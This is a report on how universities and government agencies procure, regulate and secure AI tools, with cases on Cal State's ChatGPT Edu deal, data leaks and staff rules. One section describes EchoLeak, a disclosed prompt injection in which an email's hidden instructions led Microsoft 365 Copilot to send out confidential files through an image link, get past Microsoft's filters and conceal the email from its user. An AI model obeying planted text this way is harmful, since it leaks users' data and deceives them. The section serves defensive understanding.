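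AI tools most often bypass procurement review because of their low price. Cities let employees buy things below a certain amount at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card, and many AI tools are cheap enough to qualify. A procurement director explained that the thresholds use cost to sort purchases by risk. Cost is a tolerable measure of risk for furniture, but an AI tool that costs a few dollars a month may read residents' records. One IT leader said his department had little control over what other departments bought below the threshold and often didn't know about those purchases.

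Donated software can avoid review altogether. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using software from the data company Palantir to predict where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated it, the city's usual checks did not apply. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement. AI acquired through a university partnership can bypass competition in the same way.

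A city can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the other government's terms unchanged, even if its own contract template has new requirements on AI.

These gaps come from local rules, so a city can close them. One city in the study centrally reviewed everything involving an outside company and required a written scope of work and a contract even for donations.

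In many of the cities, IT review was the only check that applied to purchased AI. Reviewers typically looked at security, ease of use, set-up and compatibility with the city's other systems. They did not usually ask whether a system worked for its purpose, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that the programmers got it right. One team buying a chatbot never discussed with the supplier the risk that it would give people false information.

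Some of the findings differ. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, that could cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. Cities with established privacy programmes asked about more than security, including how suppliers had gathered their training data and whether people had consented. In one city, a supplier refused to give basic information about its model's performance, calling it proprietary, and the IT director rejected the product. She could do so because city policy required approval through the AI review. Reviewers elsewhere could not block purchases, and many went ahead although the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. How far an IT-led review goes seems to depend on the questions its staff have learned to ask and on whether they can reject a product.

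### Free tools, added features and downloaded models

Some AI reaches people without a purchase for a reviewer to check. The simplest case is a free account, which the staff member with the complaints can open in a minute on terms the supplier wrote for the general public. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and the city's IT leader worried that it was giving away residents' information. An organisation can block such sites on its own network, as the Social Security Administration did, but staff can still reach them on personal phones.

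Suppliers also add AI to software the organisation already has under contract, sometimes without telling the customer, who may have no way to refuse. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off AI features in software their offices needed. One city stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. The HECVAT question about AI planned within 12 months helps somewhat, but only for products whose suppliers have completed version 4. SaltyCloud advises that suppliers recently assessed on the previous version can wait until their next regular assessment to complete the new one, so a product can gain AI features before its supplier has answered the new questions.

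The third gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A researcher can run a small one on a laptop without sending data to a supplier. That removes the main worry behind the questionnaire, so a security office may reasonably prefer it to a free chatbot. But there is no supplier to fill in a form, sign a contract or report a fault. The university can control what people install on its machines and which data they use, as Kentucky's draft regulation would allow, but it has to know about the model first.

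Some institutions want to run AI themselves on a larger scale. California's community colleges and the University of California are both discussing it, to save money and avoid risks to data, according to CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The IT office would then run the service as well as approve it, and would have to answer some of the questions it now asks suppliers.

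### California State University and ChatGPT

The California State University system has 22 campuses, about 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff. It bought ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions, from OpenAI without competitive bidding. The contract is OpenAI's largest with a university.

Cal State's purchase moved quickly. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that an internal planning document in December 2024 described a possible partnership as a "huge branding" opportunity. On 17 January 2025 the system's chief procurement officer signed on behalf of the trustees. The contract cost $16.92 million and covered 40,000 users for the first half of 2025, then 500,000 for the following year. It barred OpenAI from training its models on users' prompts or the answers they received, and left ownership of both with Cal State. These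 details come from DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise*, a critical opinion piece in the Chico campus student newspaper that draws on the contract itself.

Cal State's chancellor announced the OpenAI deal to staff by email in February 2025. A document from the same year, which prepared officials for awkward questions, advised them to explain the lack of a competition by saying that Cal State had evaluated various suppliers and found OpenAI "uniquely positioned" to meet its needs. Ed Clark, the CIO at the chancellor's office, told NPR that OpenAI had offered the most cost-effective way to give AI tools to more than half a million people.

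Most of those people had no say. AAUP's *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, by two San Francisco State professors who oppose the contract, reports that only two professors and one student had known of the plans, as members of a committee on generative AI that the system had not publicised. Students were also surprised. According to KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026), an officer of the statewide student association had expected the chancellor's office to consult the association first.

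By March 2026, more than 3,000 people had signed a petition against renewal, including more than 1,600 Cal State faculty, students and alumni, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*. The petition, Action Network's *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, argues that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed or trained for education. Other opponents objected to the cost while the system faced $144 million in budget cuts, or feared for their jobs. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, pointed to lawsuits that link ChatGPT to suicide and psychological harm. She told EdSource (2026) that by handing out the product, Cal State was implying that it was safe.

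Some faculty supported the deal, and data protection was one of their main arguments. Two professors at Chico State wrote that without ChatGPT Edu, people would use less secure tools and poorer students would have only the free version. Opponents largely accept that the contract protects data better than a free account does. Their complaints are about whether the chatbot gives reliable answers, how it affects learning and vulnerable students, and who had a say in the deal. Even a perfect security review could leave all of these unresolved.

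Cal State announced the renewal on 19 May 2026, at $13 million a year for three years, or about $24 a year for each student and employee. Clark said the petition did not reflect the community's overall view and that the advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewing. Both sides may be right about the committee, which gave faculty a voice in the decision, though hardly any of them knew it existed when the first contract began.

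Clark also pointed to the system's survey, which more than 94,000 people answered in autumn 2025. About 64% of students said AI had helped their learning, and 56% of faculty reported a positive effect on their work. But roughly 65% of students and 59% of faculty doubted that AI was benefiting education overall. The survey included no question on whether they agreed with the contract, so it is weak evidence for or against the purchase.

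The survey shows how little a purchase can control. About 84% of students said they used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those used the version Cal State had paid for, while the vast majority used the free one. Most students who used ChatGPT were therefore doing so at least partly outside the contract and its data protections. Students had only had their accounts since July, so the share using the paid version may have risen since the survey.

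Cal State's contract with OpenAI is still in force and runs through the 2028–29 financial year. The university system plans to move to several AI suppliers over time, according to *Senate Third Reading SB 928* (California Legislature, 2026), an analysis of a bill that would require course instructors to be human. Students at San Diego State protested in October and called for the system to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

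The dispute over who should have had a say has also gone to California's public-sector labour board, where the faculty union, the CFA, argues that Cal State had to negotiate over the AI initiative before launching it. The board issued a complaint against the university in January 2026, and settlement talks failed in March. The CFA reported that a hearing opened in June and would continue on 23 July, after which a judge would propose a decision that either side could appeal. A ruling for the union would give faculty a formal place in a process that the CIO, the procurement office and an advisory committee have so far controlled.

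In November 2026 the University of California agreed to buy ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty, a deal some faculty called "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) puts the price at $1.2 million a year, less than a tenth of what Cal State pays. In December, California's state agencies got access to ChatGPT Enterprise with no per-user fee and half-price usage, according to Constantin's *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (2026). Different terms may explain the price gap, but Cal State did not compare its price with competing bids in 2025, and it is now committed for three years.

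## What do the rules ask of the people who use AI?

People with an account on an approved AI tool still have to follow rules about what they put into it and what they do with the answers. The institution controls the account because it holds the licence and runs the login, but it has much less control over whether people check the answers.

### Two universities and a federal department

Michigan State University has its main rules on AI in two documents. The *MSU Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Generative AI) Tools*, which the university approved in August 2025, cover teaching, research and administration, and the provost's office answers questions about them. The IT office's *MSU Standards on Data Uses with AI* set out what people may do with each type of data.

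Palo Alto University, a private university in California that trains psychologists and counsellors, has a single AI policy, which is the responsibility of its IT office. The posted copy has blank date fields and reviewers' comments in the margins, so the university may still be working on it.

The US Department of the Interior manages the national parks and much other federal land. Its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) covers employees and contractors. The CIO and the chief AI officer own the policy jointly, and the chief AI officer is both "risk reviewer" and "lead GenAI advocate".

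| | Michigan State University | Palo Alto University | Department of the Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Any tool, but staff should use approved tools for administrative work | Any tool, for low-risk tasks | Any tool, including personal accounts |
| Student records or personal information | Only licensed tools that IT has approved for the purpose | Only approved tools, with approval and safeguards | Only tools inside an approved "trust boundary" |
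| What users must check | Accuracy, tone and appropriateness | All output before use; qualified staff check clinical notes | Facts, against independent sources, and signs of bias |
| Forbidden | Deceptive content and impersonation; health records in any AI tool | Decisions that rest on AI alone; AI judgements of suicide or abuse risk | Sensitive data outside the boundary |
| Who enforces | IT may read prompts and outputs; existing misconduct procedures apply | Provost for faculty, human resources for staff, honor code for students | Managers ensure compliance; IT and security staff monitor access |

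At all three, the contract behind an account matters more than the product's name or price. According to Michigan State University's *Powerful AI tools* (2026), a department can buy a version of ChatGPT with stronger data protection, but an employee who pays for a personal subscription gets no such protection and has to treat the subscription like a free account. The University of Arizona's *AI Tools Guide* limits both free and paid personal accounts to public data. Palo Alto classifies Anthropic's Claude Team, which the university provides, as an approved tool and a personal Claude account as a public one.

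This makes sense as data protection, but the contract doesn't necessarily change how the model answers. A summary from the approved account could be slanted in much the same way as one from the personal account.

The Department of the Interior applies the same idea to parts of a product through its "trust boundary", which it compares to a security fence that manages access to data. A tool may have a "work" mode, which draws on the user's email and files, and a "web" mode, which sends the prompt over public networks. The department can authorise the work mode for sensitive data but does not authorise the web mode, so an employee can break the rule without leaving the approved program.

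Other federal agencies set different limits on what staff may enter into AI tools. CSOSA's *PS 2040 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, bars personal and sensitive information from AI tools, however staff access them, unless the IT office authorises a specific business purpose. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets limits that depend on the tool, so staff may not enter anything more sensitive than open data into a tool cleared only for open data. The National Archives office that oversees classified and other controlled information has issued guidance on such material for the whole government (ISOO, 2026).

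### The complaints under four sets of rules

At Michigan State, the staff member with two hundred student complaints would first talk to a supervisor, because the university expects people to agree on the scope of AI use before they bring it into their work. The guidelines allow staff to use AI for administrative tasks such as summarising documents, as long as they use an approved tool.

It is harder to find out which tool staff may use. The IT office's standards let staff put student records into a licensed tool that the university has approved for them. But the same standards class student records as confidential data, which nobody may put into any AI system without documented approval from the IT governance, risk and compliance office and written consent from all necessary parties. If the students are necessary parties, the staff member may need written consent from two hundred students.

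Michigan State University's older page *Generative AI* lists Microsoft Copilot, used with a university login, as the only tool that IT has approved for student records. The page is still online, though the 2025 guidelines replaced all earlier guidance. Copilot is probably still acceptable, but a careful employee would ask the security team first.

Palo Alto University's guidance on using AI with student data differs from page to page. In its *AI Use Quick Guide*, the university tells people not to use AI tools, "especially" public ones, for student data. *AI Usage by Data Classification* allows restricted data in approved tools under certain conditions. The *AI Tools* page permits student records in one approved tool, Google Gemini, within the university's own Google environment, but not in another, Copilot. Someone who read only the quick guide would conclude that no AI tool was allowed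 for student data, and someone who assumed that all approved tools had the same rules could break them by putting student records in Copilot.

Michigan State's older page directs users to Copilot for the complaints, while Palo Alto keeps the complaints out of it. The two universities may mean different products. Michigan State offers a free chat version, whereas Palo Alto's entry is for the Copilot inside Outlook, Word and SharePoint, which can draw on any file the user has permission to open. Palo Alto warns users to check those permissions before writing a prompt.

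If the summary will be used in decisions that affect students or employees, Palo Alto also treats the work as high risk, and the staff member needs approval from IT and security, another body such as the provost's office, or both. The rule depends on the purpose of the work as well as the data. The Department of Energy is stricter and requires system owners to get the chief AI officer's approval for every high-impact use, even if they are only using an already approved tool for a new task.

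At the Department of the Interior, the complaints might come from visitors to a national park. Visitors' names make the complaints sensitive, so the employee must use a tool inside the trust boundary, without its web mode. The department advises employees who can't tell which tools are inside the boundary to ask the bureau's leaders who manage IT. If the employee removed the names and nothing else in the file was sensitive, the department would allow a personal account, although it prefers approved tools. Someone must review the summary before it goes into an official document, and the document should say that AI helped write it.

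The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* advises agencies on what access to give employees, contractors and consultants. It covers tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including versions built into other services. Each agency adapts the advice to its own risks and operations, alongside the government's AI policy, its protective security rules and its advice on approved providers. Officials at different agencies could therefore get different answers to the same complaint.

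The protective security rules include an advisory on using AI with information marked OFFICIAL, the marking for routine government business. Complaints with names attached may need a higher marking, so the Australian official, like the American ones, has to classify the file before choosing a tool. The agency is the most likely to stop a breach because it decides what its staff can access.

Canada's federal government asks officials to make their use of generative AI fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant, and McGill University has borrowed the list for its own guidelines. These broad principles are easy to remember, but the staff member would still have to work out how they apply to a file of complaints.

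### Checking the summary

All three American rulebooks in the table require people to review what the tool produces, however secure the tool is. The Department of the Interior is the most explicit, warning that even the most secure environment cannot protect users from misusing the AI's output. It explains that a model may confidently state an invented fact or give different answers to the same question, and that subtle bias is hard to detect.

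The recommended checks are better at catching invented facts than missing ones. The department suggests asking the model for its references, giving it enough context and comparing the answer with independent sources. If the summary includes a complaint about a hall of residence that nobody made, the staff member can search the file for it in a minute. But nothing looks wrong in a summary that leaves out most of the complaints about the staff member's own office. To notice, the staff member would have to read the complaints, which the tool was meant to avoid. Reading twenty complaints chosen at random would be a reasonable compromise, but none of the rules includes this check.

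The Department of Energy comes nearest to covering this case. It makes users responsible for the completeness of AI output as well as its accuracy, and requires them to check it more carefully when the risk is higher. Michigan State's guidelines are less consistent. They allow staff to use AI to summarise documents, but warn only students that AI tools "are not yet reliable sources for accurately interpreting or summarizing evidence." The warning dates from August 2025, and the tools have improved since.

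Palo Alto goes well beyond a general duty to review, but only in its clinics. Clients must give written consent before anyone uses AI in connection with their care. The university must evaluate clinical tools for bias before adopting them and monitor them afterwards. A licensed supervisor or other qualified person must read any progress note that AI drafts. Nobody may use AI to determine the risk of suicide, violence or abuse.

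The margin comments suggest how some of this got into the policy. One reviewer pointed out that the draft left decisions on clinical AI to IT and legal staff, and said that clinicians should be represented too. Reviewers also asked for written consent and an evaluation of bias, and both are now in the text. In a comment beside the quick guide, a reviewer asked who would be liable if a student counsellor relied on an AI draft that left out subtle signs of suicidal thinking. The complaint summary had the same fault, but here the omission could lead to a death. The IT office's policy covers this risk because someone who knew about clinical work read the draft.

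### What happens to people who break the rules

Palo Alto grades violations by severity. Failing to cite AI-generated text is minor, and using an unapproved tool for work with internal data is moderate. Academic misconduct, research fraud and exposing student, health or financial records are severe. Penalties range from extra training to dismissal. The policy's examples don't include acting on a bad AI summary that nobody checked, although the policy forbids relying on AI alone for decisions and makes harm to individuals a factor in severity.

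At Michigan State, IT reserves the right to read prompts, uploads and outputs and to investigate misuse. The university then applies its ordinary misconduct rules and must show that a violation was more likely than not. Syracuse University's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* direct reports of suspected misuse to the Information Security Office, which handles them under its security incident plan. That works well for a leaked personnel file, but a student who thought an AI summary had misrepresented a complaint would be less likely to think of the security office.

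The Department of the Interior's policy lists no penalties. The department wants staff to record when they accept a risk, and it suggests exploring rewards for "responsible risk acceptance that accelerates progress". It is trying to change the habits of employees who would rather refuse than approve, an unusual aim for rules from an IT office.

### Guidelines from 43 universities

Four rulebooks are too few to show what is typical. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, by Ng, Li and colleagues, covers 43 universities in 12 countries, mostly near the top of a world ranking. Between June and December 2024, they collected the universities' English-language guidelines on generative AI in teaching and learning. They also found separate documents from the IT or information security offices of 19 of the universities.

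The researchers developed a list of codes by reading the guidelines, then marked where each theme appeared. Two of them independently coded 22 guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is substantial agreement, though individual coding decisions could still be disputed.

Thirty universities discuss personal or sensitive information in their guidelines, eight mention malicious use, and four discuss vulnerabilities, bugs and exploits, including jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's restrictions. Cornell worried that students might use jailbreaking to get homework answers. The universities were mostly concerned with suppliers that misuse data and users who are careless or dishonest. Few considered an outsider attacking the AI system itself.

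Besides data security, many of the universities' guidelines warn about false information, bias and over-reliance on AI. But Ng and colleagues found that the guidelines were generally less specific about how privacy and security risks connect to other safety concerns.

IT offices did the more concrete work. They published their assessments of particular tools, kept lists of approved services and monitored use. For example, Oxford's security staff warned that Microsoft 365 Copilot could put confidential data at risk because people often manage file permissions badly. Even so, 16 of the 19 institutions with IT documents simply referred students and staff to existing data protection policies. Imperial College London was an exception. Its data protection officer listed what to record about an AI system, such as the software version and any pre-trained components from other companies.

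All three Canadian IT documents link to their university's guidance on teaching, but five of the eight American ones don't. A lecturer who found only an IT page without that link could learn which tools are safe for student records but not the university's position on AI in marking.

### Passing responsibility to users and suppliers

Ng and colleagues found that universities commonly make individuals responsible for their use of AI. UCLA tells users to inform themselves about the limits of generative AI and to review its output closely. The University of California, Berkeley warns that people who accept a supplier's click-through terms without authority to sign may face personal consequences. The Tokyo Institute of Technology leaves the use of generative AI to its students' good sense. Under many guidelines, people are also expected to choose a safe service from the many available, without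 a detailed evaluation of the choices.

Suppliers take on the rest through licences, which deal mainly with the risk that the supplier might train its models on student data. ETH Zürich, for example, refers users to Microsoft's own answers about data protection, and Microsoft offers the same terms to all its university customers. Ng and colleagues interpret this as universities shifting responsibility to suppliers when they could be tailoring their own safeguards.

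That criticism is a little harsh on the universities. A university that signs an enterprise agreement with Microsoft gets promises that a lecturer could not negotiate alone. Universities also carry out security assessments before they recommend a tool, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge. The weakness is in how responsibility is divided between the supplier, which answers for what happens to the data, and the user, who answers for whether the output is right. If Copilot slants summaries in the same direction for every department, each user sees only one summary, and nobody is responsible for comparing them.

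The study also dates from 2024. It covers highly ranked, research-intensive universities that publish in English, and public guidelines may differ from what staff do. Some universities have since changed their guidelines. In November 2024, the University of Guelph in Canada had a guideline that dealt only with security risks. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) replaced it in June and adds lists of permitted and unauthorised uses, rules on disclosure, and guidance on AI agents and on AI in hiring, research and coding. Guelph's IT office still publishes the guideline, which suggests that rules from an IT office can expand beyond data protection, although the guideline is also now tied more closely to the university's data classification policy.

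### A collection in which few policies mention data

*Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026), a study from Madrid, seems to contradict Ng and colleagues. It analysed 91 university policies on generative AI from nine countries, 75 of them from the United States. Only 13 policies (14%) address data protection or confidentiality, and only three mention checking for accuracy or invented content. The most common theme, found in 42 policies, is that students or staff may use AI under certain conditions. Thirty policies leave the decision to the instructor.

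Díaz and colleagues also sorted the policies by topic. Of the 91, 73% deal with teaching, 56% with governance, and 16% with operations, such as budgets and technical infrastructure. Only four institutions cover all three. On these figures, university AI policy is mainly about coursework and rarely covers the IT office.

The two samples contain different kinds of documents. Díaz and colleagues used a collection that a teaching centre at Western University maintains on a shared online board, with help from anonymous contributors. People who care about teaching would naturally add teaching policies, and a university's data rules are often on another website. Anyone who collected only the provost's guidelines from Michigan State would miss the IT office's standards, although the guidelines also discuss data at length.

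IT documents are only part of the explanation, because the 30 universities in Ng and colleagues' count discuss sensitive data in their teaching guidelines. Ng and colleagues picked highly ranked universities, which tend to publish fuller guidance, and looked for privacy and security. The Madrid researchers coded 12 broad themes across a wider mix of institutions. A passing warning not to paste in personal details might count in one study and not in the other.

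Neither figure is a good estimate for universities in general. Ng and colleagues show what well-resourced universities write when they cover the subject fully, and the Madrid study shows what instructors collect when they want to know how others handle coursework. The Madrid figures are still evidence against any claim that security offices dominate all AI policy.

### Whether people know the rules

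The EDUCAUSE survey is the best evidence on whether staff know these rules. Zoom, which sells an AI assistant, sponsored the report but had no editorial influence on it, according to EDUCAUSE. Four associations emailed the survey to people who work in higher education. Of the respondents, 39% were managers or directors, 32% professional staff, 16% executives and only 12% faculty. Nearly nine in ten worked in the United States. People with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer.

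In this sample, 94% had used AI for work in the previous six months, but only 54% knew of a policy on doing so. Even among executive leaders, 38% knew of no policy. The share was 30% among cybersecurity and privacy professionals, but that figure is rough because the group had only about 40 people.

Uncertainty about policy did not seem to keep many people from using AI, since only 15 respondents gave it as a reason for not doing so. Knowing that a policy existed didn't always help, since just over half felt confident using AI under the rules they had.

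Some of the confusion comes from the rules themselves. An employee at Palo Alto can find three different answers about student records on the university's website. The guidance can also be hard to read. Ng and colleagues found that the guidelines they studied required college-level reading skills. On the Flesch scale, where a lower score means harder text, the North American guidelines averaged 27 and the European ones 38.

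Staff also worry about risks that the data rules don't cover. When EDUCAUSE asked about the most urgent risks, 55% chose an increase in misinformation, 51% chose insufficient data protection, and 41% chose being unable to evaluate what AI produces. The duty to review output depends on people already being able to evaluate it.

### Shadow AI

The survey is less informative about how many people break the rules. EDUCAUSE found that 56% of respondents had used tools from outside their institution, but this includes people whose rules allow it, and the survey did not ask what data anyone had entered. Some respondents may also not have admitted using a forbidden tool. The share who break the rules could therefore be well below 56% or, less probably, above it.

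Agencies that watch their own networks can catch some of it. ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) describes a senior official at the US government's cybersecurity agency who had asked to try a public AI tool and then set off security controls by using it with sensitive contracting information. A university is less likely to see what a lecturer types into a phone at home.

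Many people argue that strict rules make this worse. Díaz and colleagues write that restricting access to AI doesn't stop people using it but "just pushes it underground". They base this on earlier work and did not measure hidden use themselves. They were thinking mainly of students, whose teachers then lose the chance to discuss AI with them, but the argument also applies to staff. An employee who expects a refusal, or who has waited weeks for a reply as Lavinda did, may open a free account and say nothing. The security office then never hears about the tool and can't warn anyone if its supplier has a breach.

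Strict rules can't explain most of the use of outside tools in the EDUCAUSE survey. Among respondents who knew of a policy, 47% called it permissive, 30% neutral and 14% restrictive, according to *The AI Implementation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), a commentary on the survey. Only 54% of all respondents knew of a policy, so those who called it restrictive were about 8% of the sample. Even if all of them had used outside tools, they would account for about one in seven of those who did.

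A shortage of tools may matter more. Half of the respondents who wanted to use AI said their institution provided only some of the tools they wanted. Another 10% said it provided none, and among faculty the figure was 23%. But people may not switch to a good tool even when their institution provides it. At Cal State, most students who used ChatGPT kept using the free version after the university had paid for a better one.

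Strict rules for a few kinds of data can also be justified, even if people sometimes ignore them. Michigan State warns its users that nobody can take back information once it has gone into an AI tool. A firm ban that keeps most health records out of personal accounts does some good, even if people still put their meeting notes there.

Institutions can therefore be strict about data without being strict about tools. The Department of the Interior allows personal accounts for information that isn't sensitive, so its employees have less reason to hide their use. Syracuse allows only approved tools for university work, but offers eight of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Either approach might bring more use into the open than a ban that offers no alternative. EDUCAUSE didn't ask people why they had used other tools, so its data can't show which approach works better.

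## Which risks does this approach catch?

Many of the problems with AI tools are leaks of confidential information, which security offices have worked to prevent for decades. For example, an employee might paste a confidential file into a public chatbot, or an attacker might trick an AI office assistant into revealing documents. Security offices already have controls for problems like these. Organisations rarely publish figures on the leaks they have prevented, so most of the evidence that the controls work comes from individual incidents.

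### Confidential files in a public chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting information to the public version of ChatGPT and was caught. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks. Sakellariadis reported the uploads for Politico in January 2026, in *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Gottumukkala had previously been South Dakota's chief information officer, so he was probably familiar with rules about data.

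Gottumukkala needed special permission from the CIO's office at CISA to use ChatGPT, and the agency has described his access as "short-term and limited". His uploads set off several automated warnings meant to prevent the theft or accidental disclosure of government material. Organisations often use data loss prevention software for this. It checks data leaving the network for signs of sensitive content, such as identity numbers or a document label, and then warns someone or blocks the transfer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the alerts led to a department-level review of whether federal information had been improperly exposed.

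The controls caught the uploads but didn't prevent them. The weak point was the exception, because permission to use a tool is different from permission to put a particular file into it. Under a rule like the Department of the Interior's, which keeps sensitive files inside approved tools, the uploads would have been a clear breach whatever access Gottumukkala had. Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2026) wrote to ask him what guidance he had received on the scope of his access, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. An exception procedure should settle both points before anyone gets access.

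Employees of the Dutch city of Eindhoven caused a larger leak by uploading personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes this to ignorance and convenience. Lintermans reports that the city examined a 30-day sample of uploads, from 23 September to 23 October 2025, and found CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on care for children and families. The city notified the national data protection authority on 23 October and blocked ChatGPT and similar sites.

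Blocking is simple, since the network refuses to connect to listed addresses. It should have ended most uploads from the city's own network, though neither account gives figures from after the block. The city learned from monitoring which kinds of records people had uploaded, so it knew it had something to report. But a 30-day sample can't show what people uploaded before that period, and Westhoeve describes the scope of the leak as unclear.

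The Dutch privacy authority recorded dozens of breaches involving workplace chatbots in 2025, according to Rankiteo's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*. The real number is probably higher, since organisations can only report leaks they have noticed.

### Training on customers' data

An approved tool still sends data to a supplier, and universities rely mainly on contracts like Cal State's to stop the supplier from training models on that data.

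Such a contract protects people only if the supplier can tell that they belong to the university, so universities insist on their own login. With single sign-on, a person uses one institutional username and password for many services, including outside ones. The supplier's system recognises the account as the university's and applies the university's terms. Staff and students at the University at Buffalo sign in to Microsoft's Copilot Chat this way. Once they have signed in, Microsoft does not train its models on anything they enter or receive, according to *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026). The login also lets the university close an account when somebody leaves.

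It is hard to show that these contracts reduce harm, because a university can't inspect how a supplier trains its models. But a supplier that broke its contract would face legal claims and might lose its other university customers. That seems a fairly strong incentive to comply for a company that sells the same terms to thousands of institutions.

### Student, health and government records

Classification is the main safeguard for data that carries legal duties. The staff member with two hundred student complaints doesn't need to understand FERPA, only to know that the file is Restricted and which tools may receive it. Lawyers and privacy staff interpret the statute once so that everyone else can follow the label.

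The University at Buffalo bars restricted and private data, including student records and research data, from any AI tool it has not explicitly authorised. Data loss prevention software can help enforce such a rule by reading a file's label. It can stop someone from uploading a complaints file marked Restricted to a public chatbot, even if that person has forgotten the rule. The protection fails if nobody labels the file, or if someone copies the text into an unlabelled document and the software doesn't recognise the content.

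The law also strengthens the security office's case, because a dean who dislikes a ban on a tool will find it harder to argue with a legal duty to protect student records. Breaches of these duties can reach an outside regulator, as Eindhoven's did, so the office isn't the only one checking.

### EchoLeak, an attack by email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending its user an email, because Copilot reads the user's emails as well as files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), named after the flaw, describes the attack.

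The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with other material to answer it. Copilot then followed the instructions and hid confidential details from the employee's files in the web address of an image. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

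Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack, but it got past all of them. One filter looked for malicious instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule limited which sites the answers could load content from. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a real target.

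A university's rules on use would have done little to stop EchoLeak. A staff member could have used an approved tool, signed in properly and entered only permitted data, and internal files could still have leaked. A vendor questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed the flaw either, since Microsoft learned of it from outside researchers. The security profession handled it through its usual routine, in which researchers report a flaw privately, the supplier fixes it, and both then publish the details. The routine worked partly because nobody disputed that an assistant that sends internal files to strangers is faulty.

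Customers can still limit the damage from the next flaw of this kind. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to controls in the catalogue that the US government uses for its own systems and for FedRAMP. One is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. If Copilot can read only a few folders, a malicious email can extract data only from those folders. Other controls restrict where information may flow, protect the boundary of the organisation's network, and keep records for investigators.

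Willison explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that an assistant becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and has some way to send information out. Removing any one of these breaks the attack, so an IT office can remove whichever it needs least. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. That would make Copilot safer but less useful to someone summarising complaints students sent from private accounts.

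Filters are less dependable than limits on access. Programmers can reliably stop the older form of injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, because the query has a fixed structure that software can check. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so a filter can't always tell them apart. Security offices can therefore limit the damage from a prompt injection more reliably than they can prevent one.

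### Files that too many people can open

Oxford's security staff worried about badly managed permissions, which often go unnoticed until an assistant searches everything its user can open. Limiting the files employees can open would reduce this risk, and it would have made EchoLeak less serious.

Two incidents at Leiden University in the Netherlands show how personal data can be exposed within an institution, though neither involved AI. In the first, someone put files containing personal data on an internal site that all staff could open. Leiden University (2023) called this human error. Leiden University (2026) reported in January that a purchasing system had later let other employees see the personal data of people who had submitted expense claims. Up to 661 staff members may have had access to the page.

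Leiden closed the site or hid the data, then used log files to find out what people had opened. A log can reduce the 661 people who could have seen the data to a much shorter list, which the privacy office can use to determine whom to warn and how serious the breach was. Leiden also redesigned the purchasing page to show only a supplier's town. Users have to open another screen to see the full address, and the system records that.

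The same controls would work with an assistant, but the log has to show which files it read as well as what the user asked, because Copilot may read dozens of files to answer one question. The HECVAT's question about logging AI activity is useful here. The best time to correct permissions is before the assistant goes live, while a badly placed file is still hard to find.

### DeepSeek and the banned supplier

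Security offices sometimes object to the company behind a product, not only to the product's settings. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

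Governments reacted to DeepSeek within weeks. In early February 2025, Australia banned it from all government devices. The Dutch government barred civil servants from using it after the data protection authority warned that uploading personal data could break privacy law (OECD, *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials*, 2025). On 11 February, Virginia's governor signed a ban, and two days later George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) applied it to the campus.

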